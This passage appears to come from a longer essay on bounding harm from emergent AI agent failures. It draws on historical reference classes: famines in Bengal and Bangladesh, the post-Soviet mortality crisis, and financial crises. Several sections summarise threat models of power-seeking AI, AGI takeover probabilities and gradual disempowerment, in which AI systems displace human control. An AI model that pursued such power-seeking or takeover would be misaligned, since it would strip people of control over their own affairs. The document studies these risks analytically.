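Steinhardt concluded from both classes that a cause of worldwide catastrophe must either start at a global scale, as a large natural event does, or be able to spread to it. Diseases and invasive species spread by reproducing, and groups of humans do so by coordinating. He compared AI to both, because it can copy itself, adapt quickly to new data and learn to coordinate, and it may seek power. As evidence against the concern, he noted that no earlier technology had caused a catastrophe by his definition, and that AI could help prevent famines. He expected AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity within 25 years.

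That forecast is a few years old and isn't a current estimate. The 5% came from the historical count, but the extra 10 percentage points were his judgment. Those points also include harm from power-seeking AI, which a bound on emergent failures excludes.

Other forecasts from around that time differed widely. Narayanan and Kapoor report on a tournament held in late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%.

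### Ordinary technologies as the class

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues for a much less alarming comparison class. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly, but over decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

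Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are costly, which would give companies and regulators time to respond. After the Flash Crash of 2010, for example, regulators introduced curbs on automated trading, including circuit breakers, which pause a market when prices move too fast. They expect AI to cause large systemic harms, such as job losses, inequality and the erosion of trust, but think these are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

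If AI belongs with ordinary technologies, the bound can be fairly low, since none of them reached Steinhardt's 1% threshold. But Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome and don't try to quantify probabilities. A median is very weak evidence about the worst case, so someone could accept their whole account of the likely future and still reject an upper bound based on it.

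The evidence for slow adoption also needs updating. *AI as Normal Technology* cites an August 2024 finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, argues that some of the paper's predictions about AI's skill at forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. Such failures would count more against the paper's view of what AI can do than against its view of how slowly institutions adopt it. Adoption probably matters more for a bound on accidents, because an agent with no access to a power grid cannot bring it down.

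In 2024 the same two authors had argued that extinction from AI has no suitable reference class. They wrote that we can't learn from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or accidents with mass deaths whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They still thought we could draw qualitative lessons from the past. Their objection is weaker against a bound on the harm from emergent failures, which need not involve superintelligence, but it is a good reason to distrust precise numbers.

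In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor respond to a writer who agrees that AI's economic effects have looked normal so far but thinks its risks are not normal. He worries that new abilities will emerge quickly and make AI dangerous in many fields, and he wants limits on what companies can release. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society more resilient. Whoever is right about policy, his position is coherent, because electricity could be a good guide to how AI affects economic growth but a poor guide to how badly agents can fail.

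### Reporting the bound under several classes

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) shows how much the answer can vary with the choice of past cases. Freitas-Groff collected past frequencies that might inform the risk of human extinction from superhuman AI and averaged the estimates within each reference class.

| Class | Quantity | Average over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Species that meet a far more intelligent one | Share that go extinct | 6.7% |
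| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

The highest figure is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Although these figures include deliberate takeover, they show how much the estimate depends on the choice of reference class.

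Choices within a class matter too. Freitas-Groff's figure for species falls from 6.7% to 0.5% with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme values. For inventions, he started from a standard assumption equivalent to having already observed half an extinction and half a survival. After n inventions without an extinction, the estimated chance that the next one causes an extinction is 0.5/(n + 1). This is about 6% for seven inventions and about 0.6% for 81, so the result depends heavily on whether one counts broad categories or individual inventions.

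Freitas-Groff thinks the complaint about reference class tennis is informative but not very damaging. Some classes are more plausible than others, and listing them shows which one a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

The worst case depends just as much on which past crises are compared. At today's population of about 8 billion, a bound based on past technologies would stay below 80 million deaths. One based on epidemics, famines and wars would have to allow for 800 million deaths about once in five centuries. One based on the mammals that encountered human hunters would have to allow for extinction.

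A sensible rule is to report the bound for several classes of past crises and explain any exclusion. Whoever builds the bound should choose the classes before calculating anything, and publish the number of events and the worst case for each. A reason for excluding one class should not also apply to a class that stays in. If someone excludes wars because people plan them but keeps computer worms, which people also write on purpose, they need another reason for excluding wars.

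If the remaining classes of crisis give different figures, the highest should set the bound, because an upper bound has to cover every comparison that nobody can rule out. Someone assessing trading agents could reasonably exclude epidemics because the agents cannot copy themselves. If the owners later let those agents launch others, the assessment would have to include epidemics again.

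## Lethal crises that nobody planned

Some past crises suggest that unplanned failures can destroy lives as well as wealth, so a bound based only on banking crises and market crashes could be too low. Some famines killed huge numbers of people in places where the food supply had barely fallen, and deaths surged in the former Soviet Union during the 1990s. In each case, governments also made choices that raised the toll, so it is hard to say how much of the harm was emergent.

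### How people starve when there is food

In *Poverty and Famines*, the economist Amartya Sen (1981) pointed out that people can starve whether or not their country has enough food. Most people in a market economy cannot live directly on what they own. They turn their land, goods, savings or ability to work, which Sen calls their endowment, into food by farming, trading or earning a wage. A person's entitlement is everything he or she could legally obtain in these ways, including any state benefits. Sen uses the word without implying that people deserve these things. People starve when none of the options within their entitlement includes enough food.

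This can happen in two ways. A family may lose part of its endowment, for example by selling its land. Or it may keep everything it had and find that it exchanges for less food, because work has disappeared or food has become dearer. For someone who lives by selling one thing, the calculation is simple:

food a person can buy = amount sold × its price ÷ price of food

A labourer sells days of work, and the price is the daily wage. Sen found records of wages and rice prices for Birbhum, a district of Bengal in British India, from before and during the 1943 famine.

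| | December 1941 | May 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily wage | 0.37 rupees | 0.50 rupees |
| Price of a seer of rice (about 2 pounds) | 0.14 rupees | 0.78 rupees |
| Rice that a day's wage could buy | 5.3 pounds | 1.3 pounds |

The wage had risen 35%, but the price of rice had risen more than fivefold, so a day's work bought 76% less rice. A pound of rice a day was roughly the bare minimum for one adult. The labourer could therefore feed himself on the days he found work, with almost nothing left for a family or for days without work.

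A sharecropper, who farms someone else's land and keeps part of the crop, might be just as poor as this labourer in a normal year. But his share is rice, so a jump in the price of rice harms him much less.

The damage can then spread to people who don't farm. Families who must spend everything on rice stop buying other things, and by the summer of 1943 the price of a haircut in Birbhum bought less than a fifth as much rice as it had in December 1941. Barbers, milk sellers and fishermen then had less to spend too, so the losses cascaded even though each household was acting sensibly.

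Sen thought rich countries avoid famine because of their social security systems, not because people there are rich on average. He expected that without these systems, many people in Britain and America would starve, given the unemployment there when he was writing.

Sen's account doesn't cover looting, or people who choose to go hungry to keep their land or animals. It also explains starvation better than deaths, many of which come from epidemics. Ravallion (1996), in *Famines and Economics*, thinks some critics misread Sen as denying that food shortages matter, since a failed harvest is one of the things that can shrink an entitlement. The real disagreement is about how much a shortage contributed to each famine.

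### Bengal, 1943

In 1942 Japan occupied Burma and cut off its rice exports, and later that year a cyclone, floods and a fungal disease damaged Bengal's main rice crop. The official inquiry into the famine that followed put the death toll at about 1.5 million. Sen calculated about 3 million, and Osmani's *The Entitlement Approach to Famine* gives two to three million.

That crop was 17% below the average of the previous four years. But Bengal had other harvests and some imports, and Sen found that the total supply for 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years. It was 13% above the supply in 1941, when there was no famine. After he allowed for wheat and a growing population, there was still about 9% more food per person than in 1941.

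The price of rice changed far more than the supply did. In Calcutta, a maund of rice (about 82 pounds) cost 13–14 rupees wholesale in December 1942 and 37 rupees in August 1943. Unofficial reports from the eastern cities of Chittagong and Dacca give prices of 80 and 105 rupees.

Sen blames the war economy for the first part of the rise in rice prices. The government printed money to pay for military construction, so soldiers and factory workers had more to spend on food while farm labourers did not. Subsidised food schemes also protected more than a million workers in Calcutta and their families. Then farmers and traders held back more of the winter crop than usual. The price of rice had more than doubled within a year, while the market interest rate in Calcutta was about 7%, so keeping rice to sell later was profitable. Others saw hungry people in the countryside and became convinced that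 prices would rise further.

The pattern of destitution fits this explanation. A survey of 386 villages found that 9.6% of fishing families and 4.6% of farm labourers' families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 1.3% among peasants and sharecroppers.

The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda disputes the claim about hoarding in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* (2010). Bengal's rice crop was barely enough in a normal year, and in February 1943 a provincial minister estimated production at 6.9 million tons against a need of 9.3 million. If traders had hidden large amounts of rice, that summer's searches should have found it. Local committees with thirty thousand temporary workers searched the countryside in June, and most places reported a deficit. Only 43 of the 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July concerned rice. In August, 2,850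 officers made 250,000 visits in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah and found almost no illegal stocks.

Ó Gráda also argues that if hoarding had caused the high prices, the release of hoarded stocks should have pushed prices very low after the next harvest. But in early 1944 rice cost about as much in real terms as it had two years before.

The searches are good evidence against large hoards held by a few merchants, but weaker evidence against small extra stocks held by millions of households and farmers. They also took place five months or more after the winter harvest, by which time people could have eaten much of what they had held back in the spring. The rural search found a little over 300,000 tons, which would have fed Bengal for less than two weeks.

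The location of the deaths is also hard to explain by a food shortage alone. Crop losses were worst in western Bengal, but nearly two-thirds of the excess deaths were in the east. Ó Gráda compared 24 districts and found that the fall in farm output did not help predict the rise in the death rate. He accepts that the evidence supports Sen in this respect.

The two agree that the market failed to bring food to the people who needed it, and much of that failure resulted from official decisions. The army had boats removed from the coast so that Japanese troops couldn't use them, which left many fishermen and boatmen without a living. Other provinces restricted exports of food. In June 1943 a maund of rice cost about 30 rupees in one Bengali market, 18 in neighbouring Bihar and 6 in Sind, in the far west of India. Under an official plan, Bengal should have received 370,000 tons of rice from the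 rest of India over a year, but only 44,000 tons arrived in the first seven months.

The most damaging evidence concerns the war cabinet in London. In July 1943 it offered 100,000 tons of barley from Iraq and at most 50,000 tons of Australian wheat as a token shipment. In September, after newspapers had printed photographs of the starving, it decided not to divert ships to carry grain before the next Indian harvest. Ó Gráda concludes that this lack of political will, not speculation, mainly caused the famine.

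Deaths kept rising after the worst of the hunger and peaked in December 1943. Bengal was by then harvesting the largest rice crop in its history, but cholera, malaria and smallpox were spreading among people weakened by months without enough food.

The Bengal famine was only partly emergent. Nobody set out to starve Bengal, and prices rose through a huge number of separate decisions to buy, sell or hold. But by the autumn of 1943 ministers knew that people were dying and put the war first. The deaths that followed were not accidental in the same sense as the earlier ones, and no available record cleanly separates the two groups.

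An upper bound should probably include the whole toll anyway. Leaving out the deaths that a government could have prevented means assuming that governments will step in next time, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

### Bangladesh, 1974

The Bangladesh famine of 1974 is a clearer case of prices rising without a fall in supply. The Brahmaputra river flooded repeatedly between June and September, and rice prices rose by 78% from July to October. Free government kitchens at one point fed 4.35 million people, more than 6% of the population. The official death toll was 26,000. The economist Mohiuddin Alamgir, whose data Sen relies on, estimated about a million deaths by January 1975 and another half a million over the following year.

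Food grain per person was higher in 1974 than in any other year from 1971 to 1975. Sen also found that the three districts a survey team had identified as famine districts had all produced more rice than the year before.

| District | Change in rice output, 1973 to 1974 | Change in rice a day's wage could buy, June to October 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Mymensingh | +22% | −70% |
| Rangpur | +17% | −58% |
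| Sylhet | +10% | −58% |
| All Bangladesh | +13% | −42% |

The floods hurt labourers before they hurt the food supply. They came in the months when farms normally hire the most workers, so work became scarce immediately. The rice crop they damaged was not due until winter. People with less than half an acre of land were about 165 times as likely to end up in the free kitchens as those with five acres or more.

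One weakness in Sen's case is that his result depends on which harvest is assigned to which year. He counts the winter crop gathered just before 1974, because that is what people were eating. If the crop gathered at the end of 1974 is counted instead, the year becomes a low point for food supply rather than a peak. Sen's choice is right for measuring how much food there was during the famine, but the later crop still matters because traders were trying to guess its size.

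Ravallion tested whether rice prices in 1974 were consistent with traders using the available information well, and concluded that traders had overreacted to the expected crop loss. He attributed a good part of the deaths to the resulting speculation. The next harvest was only about 5% smaller than the one before the famine, which had been above average.

A second study, *Speculative Price Bubbles in the Rice Market and the 1974 Bangladesh Famine*, used weekly prices to test a slightly different model, in which traders make no systematic mistakes but prices can still rise out of control because everyone expects them to rise and buys accordingly. The tests gave this model some support. The difference matters for AI agents because better forecasting might have avoided the famine if bad forecasts caused it, but might not have helped much if self-fulfilling expectations did.

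Speculation was only one cause. Prices had already risen by 7–19% a month from January to April, before any flood. *Professor Amartya Sen and the 1974 Bangladesh Famine* (1999) traces the crisis back to 1972, when inflation rose sharply and wages didn't keep up, so many rural families were already close to ruin.

Foreign policy made the 1974 famine in Bangladesh worse. In September the United States threatened to cut off food aid unless Bangladesh stopped selling jute to Cuba. Bangladesh had also just cancelled two orders of American grain because it was short of dollars. It imported 105,000 tons of grain in September and October, compared with 550,000 tons in the same months of 1973. American food shipments resumed only after Bangladesh stopped selling jute to Cuba, by which time the famine was largely over.

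Even so, the 1974 famine is probably the closest of these cases to an emergent failure. Washington's threat and the lack of grain in government stores limited the relief effort, but they don't explain why prices doubled in some districts just after good harvests.

### When markets work and people still die

The Irish famine of the 1840s began when a plant disease destroyed the potatoes that much of the population lived on. About a million people died. Because so much food was lost, the famine is a poor example of starvation amid plenty, but it is better evidence about policy. Ravallion notes that people used the writings of Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and John Stuart Mill to argue against interfering with food markets during the famines of the nineteenth-century British Empire.

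According to Ó Gráda, food markets in pre-industrial Europe worked more or less normally during famines, which is a fair reason not to blame speculators for every famine. But a market that works well can still leave people hungry, because it moves food to whoever can pay for it. In 1943 much of Bengal's rice went from hungry villages to Calcutta because buyers there could pay for it.

The size of the first shock also predicts the number of deaths poorly. Ravallion compares four African countries in 1983–84. Food output was 11% below its recent level in Ethiopia and 13% below in Sudan, and both had severe famines. In Cape Verde and Zimbabwe it was around 40% below, but neither had a severe famine, and their death rates fell. A bound that scales deaths to the amount of food or money lost at the start would have ranked these countries in the wrong order.

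It is unclear how many famines belong in the reference class. Ó Gráda's *Making Famine History* finds that war and totalitarian rule caused more famine deaths in the twentieth century than overpopulation and economic backwardness did. The largest famine, in China in 1959–61, killed an estimated 15 to 30 million people under a government that controlled farming directly. Including it would raise the bound several times over, but it is better evidence of what a powerful state can do than of what happens when nobody is in charge.

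### The post-Soviet mortality crisis

Life expectancy for Russian men fell from around 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region* reports that the rate of premature death among Russian men rose 68% over the same period, from 1,113 to 1,875 per 100,000. The rise in Latvia was almost as large.

Estimates of the total depend on the years, ages and countries included. In a 2003 article in the medical journal BMJ, Men and colleagues counted 2.5–3 million extra deaths among middle-aged Russians from 1992 to 2001. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) cites 7 million across the post-Soviet states between 1990 and 1995, including 4 million in Russia.

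One explanation for the rise in deaths in post-communist countries is that governments sold or gave away state companies too quickly. Soviet firms kept more workers than they needed, and many also provided housing, health care and nurseries. New owners cut these jobs and services, and town councils had no money to take over the services. In 2009 Stuckler, King and McKee compared post-communist countries and found that mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8% rise in deaths among working-age men.

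Critics replied that countries which privatised quickly may have differed in other ways that affected health. The economists John Earle and Scott Gehlbach found that the link between privatisation and deaths disappeared when they recalculated the measure of privatisation, allowed a short delay before privatisation could affect health, or accounted for each country's existing trend in deaths. They also found no sign of the link among Russian regions.

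Azarova and colleagues then studied individuals in 20 Russian towns that each depended on one large employer. In ten of the towns, the state had transferred at least 90% of the company's shares within two years. In the other ten, it had transferred less than half in any two years. The team matched the towns on eight characteristics, nearly all from 1991, such as income and access to doctors. In 2014 and 2015, interviewers asked nearly 14,000 residents about their parents, brothers, sisters and partners.

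Working-age men in the fast towns were 13–21% more likely to die, depending on the method. The estimate was 13% after adjusting for drinking, smoking and several other differences, with a 95% interval from 1% to 26%. The results for women also suggested higher mortality, but most were too uncertain to be strong evidence.

Two checks support the finding. Death rates in the fast and slow towns had not differed from 1985 to 1991, and relatives who spent most of the 1990s elsewhere showed no difference. But people were recalling events from more than 20 years earlier, and the study missed anyone who had moved away. Towns that privatised quickly may also have differed in ways the team couldn't measure.

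Even if the whole difference is causal, it is small next to a 68% rise in premature deaths. Nearly all the slow towns privatised too, so the comparison can't measure the full effect of privatisation, but something else must have killed many of these men.

Alcohol is the obvious candidate cause. In 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev began a campaign that raised alcohol prices and cut production and opening hours. *Alcohol-Related Morbidity and Mortality* estimates that drinking fell by about 25% between 1984 and 1987, when male deaths from circulatory disease fell by 9%. Evidence from Belarus suggests that the campaign itself saved lives. Accidental deaths in which the victim had been drinking fell by 38%, according to *Contribution of alcohol in accident related mortality in Belarus*, while other accidental deaths hardly changed. If the cause had been people becoming more hopeful under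 Gorbachev, both kinds of death should have fallen.

The campaign then faded, and in the early 1990s the state abruptly gave up its control of alcohol. Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller compared Russian regions from 1978 to 2000 and concluded in 2013 that the end of the campaign explains a large share of the crisis. On this view, many of the men who died in the early 1990s were heavy drinkers whose deaths the campaign had only postponed. *The Huge Reduction in Adult Male Mortality in Belarus and Russia* describes a "mortality wave" from the campaign that still makes it hard to isolate the effect of later policies.

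Alcohol controls probably do not explain everything. After falling by 25%, drinking rose by about 36% from 1987 to 1993, which returned it roughly to its starting level. Yet *Between ‘Pioneers’ of the Cardiovascular Revolution and Its ‘Late Followers’* reports that the death rate rose higher than before the campaign, and attributes this to a surge in drinking during a deep social crisis. Postponed deaths could account for part of the overshoot, as could more dangerous drinking by people who had lost their jobs.

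**Stress and lost work.** *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* notes that cheap alcohol arrived together with unemployment, very high inflation and unpaid wages. In 2005, Brainerd and Cutler tested six explanations for the rise in deaths, using data on countries and on Russian households. Worse health care, diet and poverty explained little. Alcohol and stress about the future both mattered, but much of the rise remained unexplained.

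Gábor Scheiring, one of Azarova's co-authors, later led a study of towns in Hungary and Russia that lost industrial jobs. More men died where industry had shrunk more, partly because men there drank more heavily. Hungary lost a larger share of its industrial jobs than Russia but had a milder crisis, which the team attributes to Hungary's social and economic policies.

These explanations overlap too much for anyone to add up their effects. A man could lose his job because of privatisation, start drinking because of the stress and die because vodka had become cheap. A study of any one of these causes will pick up some of the effect of the others.

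The post-Soviet crisis is a weaker example of emergent failure than the 1974 famine. Governments chose to privatise quickly and to stop controlling alcohol, and much of the harm looks like a side effect of those choices rather than a chain of failures in which each set off the next. But nobody intended the deaths, which came about through the separate reactions of employers, town councils, shopkeepers and millions of families. The crisis also shows that an economic collapse can kill on the scale of a great famine without a general shortage of food.

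### What the deaths do to the bound

A bound based only on financial crises includes no figure for deaths, and people may take that to mean there would be none. The cases below provide a figure. The last column shows how many people would die today if a crisis killed the same share of humanity as each case did.

| Crisis | Estimated deaths | Same share of 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1840s | About 1 million | About 6 million |
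| Bengal, 1943–44 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Bangladesh, 1974–75 | 26,000–1.5 million | 50,000–3 million |
| Former Soviet Union, 1990–95 | About 7 million | About 10 million |

The scaling is crude, since a crisis in one region doesn't automatically grow with the world's population, but it gives a sense of proportion. All four figures are well below the threshold of 1% of humanity that Jacob Steinhardt used for his list of the deadliest catastrophes, but far above what a list of market crashes and blackouts would suggest. Attributing half of the deaths in Bengal to government decisions would still leave roughly 3–5 million after scaling.

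How far these figures apply depends on what the agents do. Programs that trade shares in a single market have no direct way to cause a famine, but agents that buy grain for importers and food companies do. If they all forecast a shortage and bought early, they could push prices beyond what people who live on a daily wage can afford, as traders seem to have done in 1974. The money lost might still be small, because the poorest buyers spend so little.

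Excluding famines because governments contributed to them would also require excluding most financial crises, since governments decide which banks to rescue, how much money to print and when to close a market.

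## Choosing how to measure harm

Most records of financial crises measure harm by output loss, the production that a crisis prevents. This figure leaves out deaths, how losses are divided between rich and poor, lasting damage to institutions, and any loss of control over later decisions.

### How economists calculate output loss

Nobody can observe what an economy would have produced without a crisis, so economists estimate it from earlier growth. Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, list 164 banking crises since 1970. For each one, they fit a smooth trend to up to 20 years of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces) before the crisis, after removing inflation. They extend that trend forward and add up the gaps between it and actual GDP over the first four years of the crisis:

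output loss = sum of (trend GDP − actual GDP) over four years ÷ one year's trend GDP

Suppose GDP was 100 before a crisis and had been growing by 2% a year. The trend for the next four years is 102, 104, 106 and 108. If actual GDP is 98, 95, 97 and 100, the gaps are 4, 9, 9 and 8, which add up to about 30% of a year's GDP. With a trend of 3% a year, the loss over the same four years would be about 40%.

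Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, use a simpler method that needs no trend. They measure the fall in GDP per person from peak to trough and count any fall of at least 10% as a crisis. They found 152 such crises in 36 countries, with an average fall of 21%. The imaginary crisis above would not count, because GDP fell only from 100 to 95. A bound of "30% of GDP" therefore means little if readers don't know which method was used.

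The measured harm also depends on how many years are counted. *Recovery from economic disasters* finds that after falls of the size Barro and Ursúa study, the average loss rises above 26% within a few years, stays above 20% for as long as 20 years and takes more than 50 years to disappear. Losing 20% a year for two decades would add up to four full years of output, most of which a four-year window would miss. But a longer window also includes the effects of more unrelated events. Laeven and Valencia warn that even their four-year losses may include the effects of other shocks.

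Economic measures can also disagree about which crises are worse. Laeven and Valencia's median figures for banking crises show this:

| Measure | High-income countries | Low- and middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Output loss over four years | 32% of GDP | 11% of GDP |
| Government spending to rescue banks | 6.7% of GDP | 7.5% of GDP |
| Peak share of bad loans | 11% | 30% |

The typical crisis in a rich country is about three times as bad as one elsewhere when measured by lost output, but much milder when measured by bad loans.

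GDP also differs from what people have to live on. In Britain, consumer spending per person fell by 17% in each world war while GDP rose, mainly because the government was buying more weapons. Consumer spending per person is still an average, and Barro and Ursúa acknowledge that such figures neglect how income is distributed. If the poorest tenth of a population receives 2% of national income and loses half of it, national income falls by only 1%.

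### The Depression that did not raise the death rate

In the United States, GDP per person fell 29% by 1933, the worst year of the Great Depression. Yet life expectancy rose from 57.1 years in 1929 to 63.3 in 1932, according to *Study: Life and death during the Great Depression* (2009), a University of Michigan news release.

*Life and death during the Great Depression* (Tapia Granados and Diez Roux, 2009) compared yearly changes in the American economy and in health from 1920 to 1940. Death rates fell for almost every age group during 1930–33 and tended to peak in boom years, such as 1923, 1929 and 1936–37. Suicides rose during the Depression, but they made up less than 2% of deaths. The study did not test why health improved. In the study's news release, Tapia Granados suggested that people in a slump work less overtime, sleep more and spend less on alcohol and tobacco.

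A later team doubted that the Depression itself had done much to lengthen lives. *Great depression did not significantly improve life expectancy in the USA* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, 2011) uses death records from 114 cities and compares places by how many banks had suspended business. More suspensions went with more suicides and fewer deaths in car accidents, but had no significant link with other causes of death. Infectious diseases were killing fewer people anyway. The team thought that New Deal relief and Prohibition had probably helped to prevent a surge in deaths.

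The two studies reach different conclusions about what lengthened lives, but both found that deaths fell. The fall in deaths matters more for a bound, because it means one of the largest output losses in American history came with no general rise in deaths. The outcome might have been different without the New Deal, so the Depression is weak evidence about countries that cut support during a crisis.

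*Lives versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence from the American recession of 2007–09 by comparing areas where unemployment rose by different amounts. It estimates that a rise as large as the national one lowered the yearly death rate by 2.3% for at least ten years, and that cleaner air explains at least a fifth of the effect. This method cannot detect harm that struck the whole country equally. The paper also cites a 2016 study by Cutler, Huang and Lleras-Muney of almost three dozen countries over 200 years, which linked small recessions to fewer deaths but large ones to more. An upper bound concerns the largest crises, so it would be unwise to assume they are harmless to health.

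### Why famine deaths barely change output

A death lowers national output only by what that person would have produced. Suppose a famine kills 2% of a country's people, each of whom produced a fifth of the national average. Output falls by 0.4%, but output per person rises by about 1.6% because fewer people share almost the same total. In a real famine, hungry and sick survivors also work less, so the fall would be larger. But the calculation shows how a famine could go almost unnoticed in a list of economic crises.

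| Crisis | Fall in output | Excess deaths | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1929–33 | 29% per person | None overall, though suicides rose | Output was back on its pre-1914 trend by about 1950 |
| Bengal, 1943–44 | No comparable GDP figure; food supply was about 5% below average | 1.5–3 million | Deaths peaked while farmers were harvesting a record rice crop |
| Former Soviet Union, 1990–95 | Russia is missing from Barro and Ursúa's data | About 7 million | Researchers still counted extra deaths among middle-aged Russians up to 2001 |

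Anyone who chose the worst case from Barro and Ursúa's data would consider only the first of these three crises, because the data have no figures for the other two. Ranked by excess deaths (deaths above the number expected without the crisis), the American Depression would come last.

### Turning deaths into money

Economists can measure deaths and lost output on one scale by using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $500 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. Economists can value a year of life the same way. In one calculation, Finkelstein and colleagues set that value at five times a person's yearly consumption.

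Mohiuddin Alamgir estimated that about a million people died in the first months of the 1974 famine in Bangladesh. This example assumes a famine that kills a million people, each of whom loses 30 years of life. The two consumption figures below are illustrative.

| Yearly consumption per person | Value of one year of life | Value of one death | Value of a million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $2,500 | $75,000 | $75 billion |
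| $40,000 | $200,000 | $6 million | $6 trillion |

The deaths are the same in both rows, but the second total is 80 times the first. If the upper bound on harm from agents were $1 trillion, this famine would fall far below it with deaths valued at the victims' own incomes, but would exceed it six times over with deaths valued at the incomes of a rich country.

Valuing deaths by local income reflects how much people in each country would give up for more safety. In a worldwide bound, though, it makes a failure look smaller because the people it killed were poor. Using a single value for everyone avoids this. Anyone who publishes a bound should report the number of deaths beside the total, whichever value they choose, so that readers can apply a different one.

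Even the lower total, $75 billion, is large for Bangladesh, which had about 70 million people in 1974. If each consumed $500 a year, that total would equal more than two years of the country's consumption.

The conversion can also make a crisis look milder. When Finkelstein and colleagues accounted for the deaths that recessions prevent, their estimate of what a typical 45-year-old would pay to avoid future recessions fell by more than half.

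### Harms that growth can hide

People can lose influence over the decisions that shape their lives even while economic output grows and nobody dies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen to humanity as a whole, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems cannot run without human work. Workers spend their wages, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI can do this work better or more cheaply, companies and states that insist on human control will fall behind those that don't. Decisions then pass gradually to AI systems, and leaders have less reason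 to care what ordinary people want. States funded by oil are a partial precedent, because they depend less on taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens.

In the milder version of this future, people stay wealthy through investments or state payments but make fewer important decisions. GDP grows quickly, "potentially masking the underlying shift in economic power". In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities, even though the economy looks rich. Labourers in Bengal were in a similar position in 1943, when their wages rose but the price of rice rose far more.

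*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the result of many agents. That description also fits an emergent failure, so a defender of the bound cannot exclude gradual loss of control by calling it a takeover.

One reply is that people will find new work, as they did after earlier waves of automation. Bales notes that AI could raise demand for the tasks humans still do and create new tasks. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may be able to do the new work too.

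Another reply is that governments could tax AI profits and share them out. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. This objection is serious, but it doesn't clearly defeat the proposal, because people might secure legal rights to that income while they still have the power to demand them.

Jedlička (2026) makes the broader criticism, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, so that society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In practice, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and a trend can stall or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why humans would not notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make resistance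 harder.

Jedlička's point is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable. It gives less support to a low bound on harm, because he expects AI could provoke major social conflict, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive. Opposition also depends on people noticing what they are losing, and rising GDP could delay that.

### Damage that builds up before a crisis

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* describes a scenario, set in 2040, in which small harms build up until a shock causes collapse. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids. Any one of these problems might be manageable by itself. Jedlička criticises this scenario too for leaving out how people would push back.

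If Kasirzadeh is right, measuring output loss only from the final shock would miss much of the damage. Laeven and Valencia measure the loss against a trend from the 20 years before a crisis, so if AI had already slowed growth during those years, the trend would also be lower and the measured loss smaller.

Bales is concerned with how harms combine. He suggests four ways in which AI could leave society less able to deal with its next problem:

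- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies could use up money and staff, as Covid did in Britain's health service.
- Wealthy people who can protect themselves would have less reason to act.
- Disinformation could make it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

When harms make each other worse, measuring each one separately and adding up the results gives too low a total. The WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's health service £92 million, but that figure doesn't measure how much worse the attack would have been during a pandemic. Bales accepts that harms can also offset each other, for example if a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation.

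He raises another problem with GDP. AI systems may work best when they pursue targets that are easy to measure, and GDP is one. A system told to raise it might favour heavily polluting industries that leave people no better off. GDP would then be least reliable as a measure of harm where agents were trying hardest to increase it.

Neither Kasirzadeh nor Bales supplies a number for a bound, but their work does show what a bound on output would fail to cover.

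### The case for output

Output is still the best measure for some purposes. Economists can calculate it the same way for many countries and decades, so they can compare well over a hundred crises. The choice of trend changes the size of each loss, but Laeven and Valencia found in earlier work that the ranking of crises stays about the same when they fit the trend to different years.

Death tolls are often much less certain. Estimates for the 1974 famine run from 26,000 to 1.5 million, so the highest is almost 60 times the lowest. There is no historical series for human influence, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that they often lack outside reference points for measuring it.

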